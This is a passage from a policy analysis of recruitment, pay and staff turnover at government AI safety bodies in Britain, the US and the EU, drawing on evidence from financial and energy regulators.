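| IQ test score | 0.19 standard deviations higher |
| Pay in previous job | 22% higher |
| Personality (such as conscientiousness) | 0.09 standard deviations higher |
| Motivation for public service | 0.09 standard deviations higher |
| Job offers accepted | 58.0%, against 42.9% |

The gains in quality were modest, since 0.19 standard deviations is about three points on the usual IQ scale. Higher pay had a much larger effect on acceptance of job offers, which may matter more to a regulator that already knows whom it wants to hire. Dal Bó and colleagues also estimated the elasticity of labour supply at around 2, which means an employer who pays 10% more can fill roughly 20% more posts.

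In the experiment, the better-paid posts attracted slightly more motivated people, which gives no support to the worry, sometimes raised by opponents of higher public salaries, that the money will attract applicants who care less about public service. Higher pay also made up for drawbacks of the job such as distance from home. At the lower wage, each extra ten kilometres between home and work cut the acceptance rate by 2.7 percentage points, while at the higher wage distance made almost no difference.

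The researchers did not test whether the better applicants did better work once hired. The experiment compared two wages, one a third higher than the other, and both were fairly close to the 4,276 pesos applicants had earned on average in their last job. It is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a government raised an AI researcher's pay by a third and a developer still offered several times as much.

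### Special pay for petroleum engineers

The US government tried higher pay in a job much closer to safety regulation. After the Deepwater Horizon accident, the Interior Department replaced the Minerals Management Service, and two new bureaus took over offshore oil and gas. The Bureau of Land Management continued to oversee drilling on land. GAO reported that more than 20% of that bureau's petroleum engineers left in fiscal 2012, compared with a federal average of 9.1%. Most of the offices GAO surveyed in the three bureaus had trouble filling vacancies, and many worried about losing staff to industry.

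Interior began paying special salary rates that year. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, one of the two offshore bureaus, offered petroleum engineers, geologists and geophysicists 25% above the normal base rate in fiscal 2012 and 2013, according to FEDweek. But Congress had approved the rates only until 30 September 2013, according to BOEM's *Special Salary Rates for Key Positions*, a notice to staff in the Gulf of Mexico, so an engineer thinking of leaving an oil company could not count on the higher pay after that date.

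In May 2015, managers at the Bureau of Land Management told GAO that special pay rates and incentive payments had been "somewhat effective", particularly for recruiting and keeping inspectors. GAO's *Oil and Gas Oversight* (2016) reports that officials also credited these measures with filling posts in fiscal 2015. However, Interior had never evaluated them, so it could not tell whether the payments were too small, too large or going to the wrong people. An evaluation looks feasible, because GAO's analysts used personnel records for about 29,000 federal employees in the same occupations to model why people left.

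Recruitment may also have become easier because oil prices roughly halved in the second half of 2014 and oil companies cut jobs, making government work more attractive. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the effect of this slump from the effect of the special rates.

Higher pay also does not ensure that the people it attracts can do the work. GAO found that the offshore safety bureau's training for inspectors included no proficiency exam or certificate, although two oversight bodies had recommended a certification scheme in 2010. The bureau therefore had no exam results to show whether the inspectors it hired could spot a dangerous well.

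### Who leaves a regulator, and when

For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected the CVs of 34,064 people who had ever worked for an American banking regulator. The CVs came from a professional networking website, and the analysis covers 1988 to 2013.

About 88% of those who joined a regulator in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with about 64% of those who joined two decades later. People with a master's degree, law degree or doctorate stayed about two years less than their colleagues, a large difference when the median stay was six years. Degrees are a crude measure of expertise, but this suggests that regulators find it hardest to keep the staff other employers most want.

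Part of the decline since 1988 may come from people leaving old, short jobs off their CVs. Someone who spent eighteen months at a regulator in 1988 might have dropped that job from her CV by 2013, which would make the early stays look longer on average than they were. This affects the comparison by education less, because Lucca and colleagues compared people who had started their careers at about the same time.

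Before the 2008 financial crisis, more people left regulators for the private sector when the economy was strong, while the number joining stayed fairly steady. On balance, regulators gained staff when banks were doing badly. If the pattern holds for AI, the institutes are recruiting at a bad time, since developers are growing quickly and can afford to bid for the same people. A slump in the industry would probably help recruitment more than most changes to civil-service pay.

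### Pay that depends on promotion or performance

A regulator can also change how pay rises over a career. *Incentivizing Financial Regulators* (Kalmenovitz, 2021) examined whether the prospect of promotion affected the work of enforcement lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. In a 2019 working-paper version, Kalmenovitz matched the staff records of 1,914 lawyers to 3,178 court cases filed between 2002 and 2017. Promotion raised pay by 23% on average. Lawyers whose potential pay rise from promotion was at the 90th percentile were 11 percentage points more likely to file a case in a given year than those at the 10th.

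Good lawyers might end up in jobs with better prospects, so Kalmenovitz used a pay change that affected lawyers' prospects for reasons unrelated to their ability. In 2002, the SEC moved its staff to a new pay scale and rounded each salary up to the nearest step. Lawyers whose salaries were rounded up more had less to gain from their next promotion, and they filed fewer cases. Those with more to gain also brought more cases involving fraud or parallel criminal proceedings, so they were not just adding easy cases.

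Promotions at Britain's AI Security Institute bring similar rises, between 12% and 29% based on the midpoints of its 2026 salary bands. But an AI institute has no obvious equivalent of court cases to count. If it promoted people for completing more evaluations, they might choose quick ones.

Rewarding measured performance can also make people leave. *Escaping Pay for Performance* (Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz, 2026) examines nine reforms between 1981 and 2006 in which American financial regulators replaced mostly automatic rises with merit-based ones. It uses payroll records for 31,784 regulators to compare agencies that had adopted a reform with those that had not yet. Staff who stayed became 62% to 68% more likely than the sample average to contribute to a new regulatory document, but departures rose by 43% to 57% of their average rate. If five people in a hundred would normally have left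 in a year, a reform would raise that to seven or eight.

More people left where staff had less reason to trust the evaluations, and where they had given up little pay to join the government. Chen and colleagues also estimate that higher government pay, rather than pay that depends more on performance, reduces turnover. This estimate is from a working paper and is based on a model of behaviour, not a direct comparison. It still suggests that an AI institute worried about losing experts should first raise their pay, and be cautious about bonuses.

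### Two readings of the revolving door

Staff who move between a regulator and its industry may affect competence in two different ways. Critics suggest that regulators who want an industry job may show their interest by being lenient, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. Economists call this the "quid pro quo" hypothesis. The alternative, "regulatory schooling", is that firms hire former regulators for their knowledge of the rules and how to satisfy them. An ambitious official would then have reason to be thorough, because thoroughness builds expertise she can sell, but she would also have reason to favour complicated rules that only people like her understand.

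Lucca and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by comparing departures with the number of severe penalties, such as orders to stop unsafe practices, in each state and year. If banks rewarded leniency, fewer regulators should have left for the private sector when their agency was strict, but slightly more did. Many more people also joined regulatory agencies in strict periods, which fits the idea that they went there to learn skills then in demand.

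This result only weakly favours the expertise reading, and Lucca and colleagues call their own test "admittedly naïve". They counted moves to any private employer, so a bank examiner who left to work for a software company counts the same as one who joined a bank she had just inspected. They also counted penalties for a whole agency within a state, so the test could miss an examiner who was lenient with a future employer while her colleagues were strict with everybody else.

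Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, followed the top executives of 994 publicly traded financial firms from 2001 to 2015. When a firm announced that it was hiring a former regulator, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry. This could mean that investors value a former regulator's understanding of risk or their ability to call in a favour.

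Later changes at the firms are more informative. In the quarter after the hire, a firm's firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average, and the firm borrowed less relative to its size. Shive and Forster did not find these changes when a firm hired an executive with no regulatory experience, or one from an agency that did not oversee it. A firm that had bought protection would have had little reason to become more cautious, so the changes support the expertise reading. But the hire may not have caused the fall in risk, because a firm under pressure from its regulator might have hired a former official and cut its borrowing as parts of one plan.

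Shive and Forster also looked directly for favours and found little sign that firms received fewer penalties or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. They could see only public penalties, and concluded that any favours were "not flagrant". A bank examiner who wanted to help a future employer could do so more safely in a confidential report.

The study by Chen and colleagues adds some support for the expertise reading. Regulators who left after a performance-pay reform started their first private job on salaries 53% higher than those of comparable leavers from other agencies. The reforms had rewarded output, so the leavers had probably learned more, or found it easier to show employers how good they were. Experience may be valuable in the other direction as well. SEC regional directors with a background in finance ran more efficient and consequential investigations, according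 to Blann, in *Does the Financial Experience of SEC Regional Directors Impact SEC Investigations?*

Together, these results make it fairly likely that firms hire former regulators mainly for their expertise. They provide much less evidence about whether some officials go easy on the firms they hope to join. An official hired for her expertise might still have softened a report during her last month in government.

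That risk may be greater at an AI institute than at a banking regulator. America has thousands of banks, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so an evaluator's most likely next employer may be the company whose model she is testing. The British and American institutes also impose no penalties that a researcher could count. An evaluator could be lenient in choosing which tests to run, how long to persist and how to word the result, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

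Even if nobody is ever lenient, the institute still loses people. Employers will pay for expertise they value, so a public body that trains its staff well also makes them more expensive to keep.

### What the AI Security Institute pays

In August 2025, the AI Security Institute generally paid its senior technical staff £105,000 to £145,000, according to *Research Director* (2025), its advert for someone to lead a research team. It was willing to consider paying more for that post.

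The AI Security Institute's job advert *Misuse Red Team*, which closed on 30 September 2026, has the latest full set of pay bands. The pension figure for each band is 28.97% of the base salary.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 |
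| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

The base salary is roughly what a civil servant of the same rank would earn, and the technical allowance raises it to a level that might attract an AI researcher. The AI Security Institute explains on its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, that the allowance is an ordinary part of monthly pay and that staff can spend it as they like. The institute also keeps these posts outside the government's standard pay framework for digital and data specialists.

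The allowance does not count towards the pension. The institute's contribution of 28.97% is generous by private-sector standards, but at Level 7 it applies to only about half of the £145,000 salary, so the institute contributes about 15% of what the researcher earns. The same rate on the full salary would come to about £42,000, nearly twice as much.

Total salaries stayed the same during 2026, but base pay made up more of them. The base salary for Level 4 was £44,195 in the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advert that closed in June, and £47,355 in its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, which closed in July. The institute cut the allowance by as much as the base rose, so a researcher at that level earned the same salary, with about £915 a year more going into her pension. An older, undated advert, the institute's *Research Scientist*, has the same totals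 with a still lower base. So when civil servants' base pay rises, the institute's technical staff seem to get a better pension but no more money to spend.

The pay bands also make the likely offer look higher than it is. The institute recruits across Levels 3 to 7, and its June advert for a post requiring hands-on research experience with large language models gave a salary range of £65,000 to £145,000. But it expected to appoint at Level 4, which pays £85,000 to £95,000, or possibly at Level 5 for an exceptional candidate.

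### Working out the gap with developers

A developer usually offers a researcher mainly a salary and shares in the company, and the shares are much harder to value. She normally earns the shares over several years and may lose any she has not yet earned if she leaves early. If the company is not listed on a stock exchange, she can sell them only when it lists or arranges a sale. They may end up worth far more than the company estimated, or nothing.

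The offers below are invented to show how to calculate the gap and are not evidence of its size. In them, the developer pays twice the institute's total salary and adds shares worth the same amount again each year. The junior researcher is in the middle of Level 4 and the senior one is at Level 7.

| Per year | Junior post | Senior post |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's salary, including allowance | £90,000 | £145,000 |
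| Developer's salary (assumed) | £180,000 | £290,000 |
| Developer's shares (assumed) | £180,000 | £290,000 |
| Gap in salary alone | £90,000 | £145,000 |
| Gap with shares at full value | £270,000 | £435,000 |
| Gap with shares at half value | £180,000 | £290,000 |

The institute's pension closes very little of this gap. If the developer contributed 5% of salary, the institute's contribution would be about £4,700 higher for the junior post and £7,100 higher for the senior one, or roughly 5% of the gap in salary alone.

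If the institute raised pay by a third, the same proportion as in the Mexican experiment, the junior researcher would earn £120,000. That is still £60,000 less than the developer's assumed salary, and it comes with no shares. For 100 technical staff paid an average of £110,000, the rise would cost about £3.7 million a year before pensions and tax, which a government could easily afford. It might be worthwhile because it could persuade someone with a mortgage who was already inclined towards public service, but it would do little to attract anyone choosing mainly on money.

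In its adverts, the institute puts more emphasis on other attractions, including access to unreleased models from several companies, direct influence on government policy, and freedom to pursue research without pressure to ship a product. Some of these are hard for a developer to match. For example, an evaluator who works for one company can't easily compare its unreleased models with those of its rivals. It is uncertain how much salary people will give up for such things, and the amount probably varies a lot between people.

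### How turnover reduces competence

Suppose that a share *q* of an institute's posts falls vacant each year, that it takes *h* months to hire a replacement, and that the recruit then needs *m* months to learn the job. Every departure costs *h* + *m* months of fully competent work, so the share of posts with a fully competent person in them is about

1 − *q*(*h* + *m*)/12.

Suppose an institute has 100 technical posts, hiring takes four months, and recruits take another eight to learn the job. If 30 people leave each year, an average of 10 posts are empty (30 × 4/12) and 20 are held by recruits who are still learning (30 × 8/12), which leaves 70 held by competent people.

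These 70 also have to keep up with the technology. If each spends two months a year learning about new models and methods, the institute can do about 58% of the work that 100 competent people could do working all year.

| Posts falling vacant each year | Fully competent share | Capacity after two months a year of keeping up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 75% |
| 20% | 80% | 67% |
| 30% | 70% | 58% |

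The rate in the middle row is close to the rate at which the Bureau of Land Management lost its petroleum engineers in 2012. None of these rates was measured at an AI institute.

The calculation assumes that the number of posts stays the same, that the institute refills every vacancy, and that no recruit leaves before learning the job. It also counts a recruit as contributing nothing for eight months and as fully competent from the next day, which is too pessimistic. If recruits do half a competent person's work while they learn, the 70% in the last row becomes 80%. But experienced staff have to teach them, and if each of the 20 learners takes up a fifth of a colleague's time, the institute loses the equivalent of another four people.

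The NRC took 148 days on average to hire someone, and an inspector typically needs about two years to qualify. With 10% turnover, the same formula gives about 76% of inspectors' posts filled by a fully competent person, which is almost the same as the AI institute's 75% in the table. The nuclear regulator would lose capacity mostly because the job takes so long to learn, while much of the AI institute's loss would come from knowledge going out of date.

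At 30% turnover, halving the hiring time to two months would raise the competent share from 70% to 75%. Reducing turnover to 20% instead would raise it to 80%. If every recruit came from a developer and needed only two months to settle in, the share would be 85% even with 30% turnover. The revolving door can therefore help an institute that also hires from industry. Some of those recruits might still own shares in their former employer, though, and the institute would have to keep them away from that company's models or require them to sell the shares.

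An average also hides singletons, the posts that depend on one person. The institute may have only one evaluator who can judge whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon. If that person leaves, the institute has nobody in the post for four months and a beginner for the next eight.

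## Staffing records of the government AI institutes

The turnover formula requires the share of an institute's specialist posts that fall vacant each year. Outsiders do not seem to have that figure for any of the three government AI bodies, but they do have budgets, occasional headcounts and news about senior people. This record is much fuller for the British body than for the other two.

| | Britain's AI Security Institute | The US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
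|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | About $10 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | 14 researchers in 2023, about 30 technical staff in spring 2024, over 100 by 2026 | Unclear | More than 140 planned in 2024, including lawyers and administrators |
| Leadership | An interim director in late 2025, two directors by November 2026 | One director dismissed within days and another gone after three months, both in 2026 | Run as part of the Commission's digital department |
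| Hiring rules | Some specialists hired without open competition | Federal hiring rules and pay limits | Temporary contracts for many specialists, on EU pay scales |
| Known departures | Chief scientist, chief technology officer (now vice-chair), a senior adviser | At least three directors since early 2025 | Unclear |

### How fast the British institute grew

The AI Security Institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government launched in June 2023. The taskforce had 14 researchers when a minister answered an early question from an MP, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. By spring 2024 the institute had about 30 technical staff. That May, a House of Commons committee called the team "impressive and growing" and wanted the next government to continue to let the institute recruit the people it needed, according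 to Research Professional News.

The latest official count is in the 2026 annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the institute until July 2026. In it, DSIT's top official, Emran Mian, wrote that the institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, gives the institute roughly 100 employees in all. Both figures can be right only if almost all employees are technical, which is unlikely, so the newspaper probably left out the administrators or rounded down.

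Tripling a technical team in about two years is impressive for a public body that pays much less than its competitors. But headcounts show only net growth, not how many people left. To grow from 30 to 100, the institute would have had to hire about 83 people if 10% of the staff left each year, or about 109 if 30% did.

The institute had only about 30 technical staff in spring 2024, so at least 70 of the 100 or more it had in 2026 must have joined in the previous two years, which is about how long an NRC inspector needs just to qualify. The comparison is a little unfair, since many of the institute's recruits had already worked with advanced models elsewhere, and two years' experience of older models may be of limited use for testing new ones. Still, very few people at the institute can remember, as nuclear inspectors often can, how a company answered the same question three years ago.

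### Hiring without open competition

The law normally requires the British civil service to recruit on merit through fair and open competition. This means advertising a post, waiting for applications and comparing candidates, which takes months. AI companies often take about a week from application to first day, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). A good candidate could therefore accept another job before a government panel had met.

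The Commission, which regulates civil service appointments, can make exceptions under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act. An exception must meet a civil service need or support a government employment scheme. In 2024 the institute asked for help, and DSIT made a business case, arguing mainly that the team had to start work quickly on an urgent goal and that the rest of government lacked the skills.

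The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals": it approved a class of appointments in advance, and the institute could then hire a small number of people within set limits. The limits covered the type of role and the selection process, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the appointments and held regular discussions with the institute. Once satisfied, it expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions that DSIT could use. It has since offered the same approach to other organisations.

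Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, said the process had enabled it "to compete successfully for highly technical, globally sought-after talent". Both she and the Commission were describing their own achievement, and the Commission does not say how many people were hired this way or how many stayed. But the explanation is plausible, because the institute could not match developers' pay and so had a strong reason to avoid also losing candidates through delay.

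Faster hiring could substantially increase competence. In the earlier example with 30% turnover, hiring in one month instead of four would raise the share of posts held by fully competent people from 70% to about 78%, without raising anyone's pay.

These exceptions give departments access to specialists only for a fixed period. Suppose every specialist came on a two-year contract and left when it ended. Half the posts would fall vacant each year, and even if hiring took one month, only about 63% of posts would be held by a fully competent person. The real figure is probably much higher, since some people will win permanent posts and others never needed an exception. The short contract may also attract people who would not consider a career in government but would happily spend two years there. The institute still has to persuade them to stay, or replace them in time.

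The safeguards mostly protect fairness between candidates. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 (director level) and above, so the published list would not include the institute's ordinary researchers, who rank well below that. The safeguards the Commission describes apply to how the institute selects a researcher. Separate rules would have to cover whether she may test models built by a company whose shares she still owns. These limits matter more when an institute hires quickly from a small field, because existing staff are likely to know the candidates and many candidates will have worked for the same few developers.

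The benefits of the class approvals seem to outweigh the drawbacks. Open competition protects the public from officials who hire their friends, but a technical interview can provide some of the same protection. An institute that first sets out what a post requires can defend an appointment even if it advertised the job only briefly.

### What the British budget can buy

*AI oversight*, an opinion piece in the Indian business newspaper Mint, put the institute's budget at about £66 million a year and said the government had given it £240 million in 2025. The £240 million is between three and four times the annual budget, so it probably covers several years. The New York Times article gives a total of £360 million in government backing, which may include money from the institute's first years.

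In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Together with the £240 million, this makes £360 million, which matches the New York Times figure only by coincidence, because that figure was published five months before the announcement. The new money would raise the annual budget by a little under half, to £96 million, if it were spread over four years, and would nearly triple it if it were spent in a single year.

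Technical salaries take up little of the £66 million. If 100 technical staff earn an average of £110,000, their pay comes to £11 million a year, or perhaps £14 million with pensions and employer's tax. That leaves more than three-quarters for other staff, computing, outside contracts and grants. The AI Security Institute puts its grant funding at more than £15 million, but does not say over what period.

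Raising technical pay by a third would take only about 6% of the institute's annual budget, so a shortage of money can't explain why its advertised salaries stop at £145,000. The limit more likely comes from government pay rules and the awkwardness of paying a researcher far more than the officials she reports to. Ministers could raise the limit, but other departments with scarce specialists would then ask for the same.

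The £120 million may also make it harder to recruit people who understand both biology and AI. The same package included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The lab will need the same specialists as the institute, and there are not many of them, so the two government bodies could end up competing for staff.

### The people who left, and why

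Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, announced in May 2026 that he would leave. He had joined from Google DeepMind, accepting the job in December 2023 and starting in April 2024. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a non-profit there for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He planned to keep advising the institute.

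Irving calls it his favourite job so far. He found that almost all his colleagues took AI seriously and wanted to improve the world, and he valued that the research led to government decisions more directly than usual. In his first few days, officials asked him to check the technical wording of commitments AI companies were about to make at a summit in Seoul. He also had a lot of contact with senior decision-makers who wanted to understand the technology.

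He was recruiting his own successor when he wrote this, so he had good reason to emphasise the attractions. His admission that he had misjudged where safety research could be done is more informative. When he left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because he believed the important research needed a developer's resources. He now considers this "a bad take". Some work is still easier inside a company, such as research that needs full access to a model's internals, but he found much more room for independent research than he expected. If other researchers at developers make the same mistake, the institute is losing candidates who have never seriously considered it, and it could reach some of them just by describing the work better.

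Irving's departure also shows that a higher salary can't keep everyone, since he left to live on another continent and start a non-profit. The institute could perhaps have kept him with an office in California or a remote post, but that would have weakened security and reduced his contact with ministers, which he valued.

Replacing Irving may be difficult because his job had become broad. At first he spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases. By the end he spent about 20% on alignment and 80% across most of the institute's research teams. A nuclear inspector would probably call this post a singleton. Other people at the institute may know more than Irving did about any one team's subject, but few are likely to know enough about all of them to notice when two teams rely on incompatible assumptions.

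Four months later, at the end of September 2026, Leung gave up her full-time roles at the institute and as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She had been dividing her time between Downing Street and the institute since becoming the Prime Minister's adviser in August 2025, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

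As vice-chair, she can still warn the institute that a research programme is going wrong, but she isn't usually there to review a test or help choose between two job candidates. The institute may have begun to lose some of this daily work a year earlier, when she took the second job. ONR asks nuclear licensees to look for people with too many roles, and a chief technology officer who also advises the Prime Minister would be an obvious example. The arrangement also had benefits, since few experts can so easily show an institute's findings to a prime minister.

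The institute thus lost the full-time service of its two best-known technical leaders within about five months. Its directors also changed. Adam Beaumont, the director in December 2025, had joined only a few months before (Beaumont 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). *AI Security Institute*, an online encyclopaedia entry, describes him as an interim director who had previously been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. By November 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the directors. Replacing an interim director is normal, but staff had to get used to new management in the same year that they lost their chief scientist. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the body since it was a taskforce, provided some continuity.

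Less senior departures rarely make the news. Peter Wallich, once a senior AI risk adviser at the institute, now manages research programmes at the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. None of these three people went to work for a developer, which is mildly reassuring. However, people who move to a non-profit or another public role have good reason to talk about it, while an engineer who doubles her salary by joining a developer may only update her online profile.

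The institute still attracts people who have better-paid options. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard, leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards. He chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. His choice fits Irving's account of why people come, but someone who can afford a lower salary at 25 may find it harder at 35, with children and London rents.

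### A new department and more work

When Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, he abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The Cabinet Office also took over responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in public services, according to its *Machinery of Government changes*.

Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake" that would waste valuable time. They have a point, since Dounreay and British Energy show that reorganisation can weaken a technical organisation. But the two nuclear operators were cutting staff, whereas the institute kept its work when it moved and received more money three months later. It also moved closer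 to the Prime Minister, which may please researchers who came for the chance to influence policy.

More practically, the institute could lose freedoms it took years to win. The Civil Service Commission had raised DSIT's allowance for hiring exceptions, but DSIT no longer exists. The Cabinet Office may have inherited the allowance or negotiated its own. Irving observed that bureaucratic friction at the institute had fallen over time, because officials who get results with unusual methods tend to receive more freedom. That freedom depends partly on the trust of the people who granted it, some of whom now work elsewhere.

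DSIT's annual report, published days before the department's abolition was announced, lists ten principal risks at the end of March 2026. One concerns a shortage of digital skills across government, but none concerns the loss of the institute's experts. Five other risks had been closed during the year, including the risk of a decline in the department's own resilience.

The institute's workload is growing at the same time. At the end of November, Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and said it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street. The institute also has to evaluate new models as they arrive. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, propose more tasks, such as helping to set requirements for private evaluation firms, but they warn against overstretching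 the technical staff, whom they call the institute's "most critical asset". British Energy's engineers ran into trouble when fewer of them had to do at least as much work. An institute could have the same problem even while growing, if ministers gave it new tasks faster than it could train people.

In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November 2026, De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, so governments may learn late what the models can do, according to a summary of the letter by the business magazine Inc. Russia. Hiring more evaluators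 would not solve this, because they can't test models they don't have access to.

The letter also contains figures that affect how an institute should spend its money. The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of 2026. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares. At the same ratio of agent costs to pay, agents for 100 technical staff on £110,000 would cost the institute about £22 million a year, a third of its £66 million budget.

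OpenAI produced these figures itself, and it can use its own models for less than it charges others. An evaluator may also need fewer agents than a developer. Even so, an institute whose staff work mostly by hand could fall behind a developer without losing any staff. The £120 million might do more for the institute's competence if it were spent on computing and access to models than if it all went on salaries. However, the institute has to avoid relying too heavily on agents from the companies it evaluates, because it is supposed to reach its own judgement.

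### The American centre

The US centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story. If an expert costs $250,000 a year including benefits and office costs, that budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Other parts of NIST may give the centre help not counted in this figure. But the centre could not build a team like Britain's on $10 million, however well it recruited.

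US federal pay rules make this harder by capping most career salaries a little below $200,000. That is more than the British institute pays but still far less than a senior researcher can earn at a developer. A larger budget would let the centre hire more people at those salaries, but it would not make any single offer more attractive.

Neither explains why the centre's leaders left. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. In April 2026 the centre got a new director, whom the government dismissed within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The pay gap does not explain a dismissal, and people rarely resign over a salary they accepted three months earlier. Political disagreement or uncertainty about the centre's role seems more likely, although a short tenure can also have personal causes.

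Specialists can continue testing models without a director, but somebody has to negotiate access with developers, decide which risks to study first and defend the results when a company or another agency objects. Candidates for technical posts will also notice that directors leave quickly. An AI researcher considering a large pay cut to enter public service wants some assurance that the centre will still be doing the same work in a year.

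The centre also stopped publishing reports, perhaps because it had too few people to finish them, because nobody had the authority to approve them, or because the government decided to keep the results secret. Only the first reason would mean that its technical competence had declined. In all three cases, outsiders lose their best evidence of what the staff can do.

Senior officials were also reportedly moving to the White House. One interpretation is that the centre is losing its most experienced people and the important decisions to the White House, leaving the evaluators with less protection from political pressure. The other is that AI has become so important that the President's staff want experts close at hand, and that the officials will have more influence there than they had at a standards agency.

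Britain did something similar when Leung divided her time between the institute and Downing Street, and again when the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, but the technical team stayed in place and received more money. The American move would look similar if the centre filled the vacant posts, kept its evaluators and resumed publication. If the posts stay empty, the government may still have the same experts, but they will be advising on policy and nobody will have replaced them in testing models. The first interpretation currently seems somewhat more likely, because the centre has lost three directors in under two years and has a budget of $10 million.

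In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The institute regained access after 17 days. Until then, its 100 technical staff could do little to test new models, and no change to their pay or hiring would have helped. The length of any such delay also depends on how fast American reviewers work, so a weak American centre could limit what the British one can do.

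### The EU AI Office

The European Commission announced in 2024 that its AI Office would have more than 140 staff. Some of them came from an existing part of the Commission, and the total included lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators as well as technology specialists. The total is therefore not comparable with the British institute's 100 technical staff, and the Office could meet the target with very few people who can test a model.

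The Office needs lawyers because developers can challenge its fines in court. Since 2 August 2026 it has had enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To defend a fine, the Office has to be right about both the law and the model, so it also needs people who can make the technical findings that its lawyers defend.

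The Commission recruited some of its technology specialists as contract agents, a kind of temporary employee who can normally stay for no more than six years. The Office therefore has to replace experienced people on a fixed timetable unless they pass a competition for a permanent post, and EU competitions are known to be slow.

The EU institutions pay contract agents on a common scale, which starts at roughly €4,000 a month for graduates and rises with experience. Most agents who move from another country also get an allowance. Contract agents pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax, so the gap with the British institute is smaller than it looks. The pay is still modest for somebody whom a developer wants to hire. The Office cannot easily add a large technical allowance, as the British institute does, because the scale is part of EU law and changing it would affect thousands of other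 employees.

One attraction of working for the Office, rather than the British or American bodies, is that developers are legally obliged to respond to it. An evaluator may prefer a body that can order a company to fix a serious flaw they have found. Whether this outweighs the pay depends on how the Office uses its powers. If it spends its first years exchanging letters with developers' lawyers, researchers will probably see little reason to join.

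### How much of this is about money

Most of the difference in size between the British and American bodies is due to money. Britain had eight times the budget, so it could hire more people, buy computing and pay for outside research. The American centre could not have closed a gap that large by changing its hiring procedures.

Pay explains much less of the British institute's success in recruiting, since the institute grew even though developers pay far more. The technical allowance, faster hiring, access to unreleased models and influence on policy all helped, but the institute had most of these advantages during the same two years, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top talent into government despite lower salaries, and cite the Civil Service Commission's account as evidence. But that account covers a pilot that made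 only a small number of appointments as exceptions from open competition, so such exceptions cannot have produced most of the growth unless the pilot later became much larger.

One could test this by looking at the other organisations that now have class approvals from the Commission. If they fill specialist posts much faster without offering an allowance or access to secret models, the hiring rules probably matter a lot. If they don't, the institute's success had more to do with the work it offers.

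For senior people, politics and private life seem to matter more than pay or hiring rules. Irving and Leung gave personal reasons, and two of the American departures happened too quickly for pay to be a likely cause. But these are only a few cases, all involving leaders. Pay may matter much more to mid-career engineers, who have less influence on policy and more reason to worry about a mortgage.

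### Turnover figures that outsiders would need

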